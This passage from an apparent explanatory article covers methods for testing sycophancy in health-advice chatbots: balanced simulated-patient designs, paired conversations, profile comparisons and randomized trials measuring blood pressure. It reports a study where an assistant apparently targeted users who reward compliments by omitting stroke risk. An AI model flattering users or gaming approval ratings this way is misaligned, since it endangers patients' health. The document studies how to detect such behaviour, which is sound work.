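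These tests exaggerate how stubborn most patients are. Joy and Farhan wrote the user's messages in advance, so even an excellent explanation couldn't change the user's mind, and Peng and colleagues told their simulated patients never to accept a refusal. Both studies covered only cases in which the patient was wrong, so an assistant that repeated "see a doctor" whatever the patient told it could score very well on them.

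*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes a better-balanced design for testing diagnosis. Each simulated patient repeats one of five beliefs, only one of which is correct, except for some who express no belief, for comparison. A developer could similarly test advice about the tablets with pairs of conversations that differ in one fact. The user insists that they feel fine in the first conversation, and that their doctor told them to stop taking the tablets in the second. A good assistant would keep its advice in the first and change it in the second.

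### Checking small groups

If 2% of users get bad advice, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain two of theirs on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Developers should therefore take larger samples from the groups most likely to reward bad advice, such as people who have recently skipped their medication or who often ask for reassurance.

Developers can also ask the assistant the same question with different user profiles. This comparison exposed the targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiment. If the medical content of the answers differs, there should be a medical reason. An assistant might reasonably discuss deprescribing with an 84-year-old woman and not with a 55-year-old man, but a user's habit of clicking thumbs-up on compliments is not a medical reason to omit the risk of a stroke.

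This kind of test needs no new technology, but there seems to be no published example from a health app that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Outsiders would struggle to run one because they usually can't see or change the profiles an app keeps.

### Live trials that measure health

A model that passes all these tests could still give accurate advice that people ignore. To find out, a developer can randomly assign users to two versions of the assistant and compare their approval and their health. Both versions should first meet the medical standards, because it would be wrong to give some users false reassurance just to measure the harm.

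Blood pressure is a practical outcome for such a trial. If readings have a standard deviation of 15 points across users, the developer would need about 900 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2 points. If the trial counted strokes instead, with the five-year risks of 2.8% and 3.3% from the earlier example, it would need about 18,500 users in each group and would take five years.

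The developer should decide in advance what to do if approval and health move in opposite directions. One reasonable rule is to reject a new version unless the trial can rule out an average rise in blood pressure of more than, say, 2 points. Approval would then be used only to choose among the versions that pass. An update that raised approval from 60% to 75% but might have raised blood pressure by 4 points would fail under this rule.

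Two of the stop-smoking trials compared ratings as well as quit rates. For chatbots that write their own advice, no published trial seems to compare two versions on both users' approval and a health outcome.
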